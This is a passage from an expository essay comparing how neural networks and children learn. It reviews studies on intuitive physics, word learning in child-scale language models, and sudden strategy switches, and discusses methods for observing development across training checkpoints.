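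Many researchers observe infants at whatever intervals are convenient. Adolph and colleagues cite a study that recorded infants' brain activity 100 times a second to catch each part of the response, but repeated the recordings every two months without a comparable reason for that interval. They also criticize an earlier study by Adolph for the same problem.

They advise using occasional observations to find the approximate period of change, then observing daily through that period, starting before the apparent onset because onset estimates based on sparse observations tend to be late. A daily interval suits studies of children because their behaviour follows a daily rhythm of activity and sleep, but training has no equivalent natural unit.

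They also argue that observing too often is a smaller mistake than observing too rarely. Researchers can thin out or smooth a dense record afterwards, but they can't recover what happened between two distant observations. This is always true for children, but researchers can rerun the interval for a network if they have a full checkpoint from before it.

### Intuitive physics in a network and in infants

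Several teams have compared the order in which networks and children learn things. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022) trained a network to predict what happens next in short videos of two blocks. After every epoch, they tested it much as psychologists test infants, by showing it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a block that stays up with too little support. They took greater surprise at the impossible video as a sign that the network had learned the rule the video broke.

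The researchers compared four rules about when a block stays up, which infants learn at known ages. They fitted a straight line to the growth in the network's surprise over training.

| What determines whether the block stays up | Typical age in infants | Slope for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the blocks touch | 3 months | 0.390 |
| Whether one block is on top of the other | 5 months | 0.261 |
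| How far the blocks overlap | 6.5 months | 0.170 |
| The shape of the blocks | 12.5 months | 0.059 |

The slopes fell in the same order as the rules appear in infants, and the team concluded that the network learned about physics as children do. But a slope measures how much the difference in surprise grew over the whole run, not when it first appeared. A block hanging in mid-air looks very different from a falling one, so it could produce a large difference as soon as the network has learned anything about falling. Two rules learned at the same time could therefore have quite different slopes. There is also a 1 in 24 chance that four rules would fall in the expected order at random.

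A year later, the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023). They used 80 pairs of videos for each rule and counted how often the impossible video was more surprising to the network. The network learned three of the four rules about support, at roughly the same rate. It did second best on the shape rule, which infants learn last. Infants learn three rules about objects passing behind screens in sequence, between 2.5 and 3.5 months of age, but the network learned all three at about the same time.

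The team had changed its measure of surprise between the two papers, but repeating the analysis of the blocks with a measure like the earlier one changed the results only slightly. The reversal more likely happened because the team now counted successes for each rule instead of comparing slopes. An earlier study by Binz and Endres, which used simpler networks and flat images and told the networks the correct answers, had found the infants' order for both blocks and screens. The order in which a network learns the rules may therefore depend on researchers' choices that have no counterpart in infancy.

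Comparing mistakes was even more revealing than comparing order. At about eight months, infants begin to expect, wrongly, that tall objects will stay put when something hits them, but the network never made this mistake. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants pick it up once they start moving around, because most of the tall things they meet are walls and furniture. The network was trained only on videos, so it had no such experience to learn from.

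### Learning words

Language offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can train a model on words that adults said to children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps to predict the age at which children learn them. The baseline already accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness and part of speech. Adding the models' learning order did not improve the predictions. AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, rose by 0.66, while the test's threshold was a fall of more than 2.

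The paper also examined 20 children individually. Models trained on a child's own language environment were slightly better at separating the words that child could say from those the child couldn't. But a simple count of word frequency did better still, and the models' advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for frequency. Any similarity in learning order may therefore come from word frequency, since frequent words are easier for almost any learner.

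Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared the speed of learning instead. The study used parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. It modelled the odds that a child says a given word as

odds ∝ (age)^κ

If children simply accumulated experience at a constant rate, κ would be 1. The estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds multiply by about 2.7 between 20 and 22 months of age, compared with 1.1 if κ were 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschool child may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

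Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. Across the checkpoints of a run, κ was around 1. These models went through the same text several times, which no child does, so Frank also trained a series of separate models to completion on between 0.5 and 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either. The learning-rate schedule within a single run could also affect how fast a model seems to learn at each stage, and training every model to completion should remove most of that effect.

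The evidence is fairly strong that children and these models learn words at different rates, but it does not show why. Frank's possible explanations are that children's memory and processing speed improve, and that they become better able to use the words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports also partly measure how willing a child is to talk, so part of the acceleration could come from children speaking more rather than learning faster.

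### Sudden switches in people and networks

The closest match between people and networks comes from a study of adults. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 small networks the same kind of task. People saw a cloud of moving coloured dots and had to press one of two keys. At first, only the direction of movement indicated the right key, and on many trials it was hard to see. Later, without announcement, colour also began to indicate the right key.

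The team counted a person as switching suddenly if their accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 people (49.5%) switched suddenly, and 39 of them said afterwards that they had used colour. Among the networks, 46 (46.5%) switched suddenly. On average, people switched 130 trials after colour became useful, and networks switched after 175.

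Each network multiplied the colour signal x by a weight w and a gate g, did the same for movement, and answered according to the sign of the total:

g(colour) · w(colour) · x(colour) + g(movement) · w(movement) · x(movement) + noise

Training penalised large gates but not large weights. While colour was useless, the penalty held its gate near zero, so the colour weight had no effect on the answers. Random noise in the updates could still make that weight grow. When colour became useful, the networks that would later switch already had an average colour weight of 1.2, compared with 0.4 in the others. The team calls this "silent knowledge".

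The weight matters because it affects how strongly each mistake opens the gate. The push on the gate is proportional to w × x × error, and the penalty pulls back with a constant 0.07. With a typical colour signal of 0.22 and an error of 1, a weight of 1.2 gives a push of 0.26, well above the penalty. A weight of 0.4 gives only 0.09, just above the penalty, so smaller errors would not open the gate. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster and accuracy jumps.

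Löwe and colleagues tested this by giving 99 new networks the weights typical of networks that had switched. The share that made a sudden switch rose to 70.7%, which is good evidence that the hidden weights helped cause the change.

The agreement between 49.5% and 46.5% is less impressive, because the team could make none or all of the networks switch by varying the amount of noise in the updates. When the team added an extra layer, only 18.2% of the networks switched. Networks with a different penalty, or none, lacked the long and varied delays seen in people. The study shows that a gradual learning rule is enough to produce behaviour that looks like sudden insight, but not that people's insights arise this way. The team presents the network as a conceptual model, not a realistic picture of the brain.

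### What a shared order implies

Children and models can learn skills in the same order because of the task itself. If one skill depends on another, any learner that masters both will need the simpler one first. If some words are far more common than others, most learners will pick up the common ones earlier. A match in order can refute the claim that the order requires a special human ability, but many mechanisms could produce that match.

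A mismatch is also hard to interpret. The network in the physics experiments saw 100,000 artificial videos of each type of event, while infants learn from everything around them and then apply that knowledge when psychologists test them with blocks. Even two identical learners might well learn things in a different order if their experience differed this much.

Shared mistakes and shared responses to extra experience are better evidence of a common mechanism than a matching order of skills. Adolph and Robinson describe an experiment on whether infants look ahead to the place where a moving object will reappear from behind a screen. Four-month-olds did so more often after watching the object move without the screen. Six-month-olds, who already looked ahead, gained nothing further. If extra examples helped a network just before it acquired a skill but not afterwards, the resemblance to infants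 would be more specific, but it still would not prove a common mechanism.

### Where training differs from growing up

A child who is tested repeatedly may learn from the test or get bored with it. Adolph and Robinson think this hardly matters for walking or talking, which children do anyway, but could distort tests of social or abstract reasoning. Adolph and colleagues suggest comparing children tested often with a control group tested less often. Checkpoints don't need such a control group, because testing uses a copy of the model and makes no updates, so it doesn't change the run. In reinforcement learning, a model does learn from the answers in the log, but it would learn from them even if nobody kept the log.

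Researchers can also restart a run from a checkpoint with different data, as Wen and colleagues did with OLMo 3, but they can't restart a child's development. The experiment with the screen compared infants who had the extra experience with infants who did not, but it couldn't test the same infant's development both with and without that experience.

Researchers also have far more access to the inside of a network than to a growing body. They can read every weight, disable a component or copy one from another checkpoint, as they did in the experiments on induction heads and on Löwe and colleagues' networks. The sensor in the lambs' legs is a rare case of comparable access, but it measured only one bone and did not alter its growth.

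Training steps do not correspond to ages. Even in children, age is a poor proxy for experience. At 12 months, infants who are still crawling tend to judge correctly which slopes they can get down, while infants of the same age who have just begun to walk go straight over the edge of slopes too steep for them to descend. In a network, the step at which a skill appears can depend on the batch size, as it did for induction heads.

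Developers also set the learning-rate schedule in advance. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten every 50 epochs, so for the last 30 of their 180 epochs it was a thousandth of its starting value. If the network had not learned a rule early on, this schedule may have caused it to learn the rule late or never. Löwe and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the rate constant. Nobody sets such a schedule for a child, and Frank's results suggest that young children learn more from each new word they hear as they grow older.

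Infants' muscles, proportions and brains change while they learn, and a baby may start to walk partly because its legs have become strong enough. A network has no body that matures, and most networks keep the same number of layers and weights throughout training.

Deleting observations hides reversals in the same way whether the record describes a baby or a language model, but the specific numbers apply only to infants' motor skills. With a week between visits, researchers caught about a fifth of the switches because of how often those skills come and go, and nobody can convert a week into a number of training steps.

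### Whether close observation shows ordinary change

Microgenetic studies often speed up change by giving children many similar problems in a short time. In *Microgenetic Study of Change*, Kuhn (1995) asked how much the results show about how children change naturally. The answer depends partly on whether children can change like this at any time or only when they are already in transition, and on whether a change in one area extends to others. After weeks of concentrated practice, a child may discover a strategy that they would not have found in ordinary life.

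Checkpoints avoid the most obvious form of this problem, because observing a run gives the model no extra practice. Another form remains, because the runs that researchers record most closely are seldom the ones they most want to understand. Olsson and colleagues saved far more copies of their small models than of their large ones, and Nanda and colleagues studied a task that does not require a neural network. These settings may be unrepresentative even though the measurements did not affect training.
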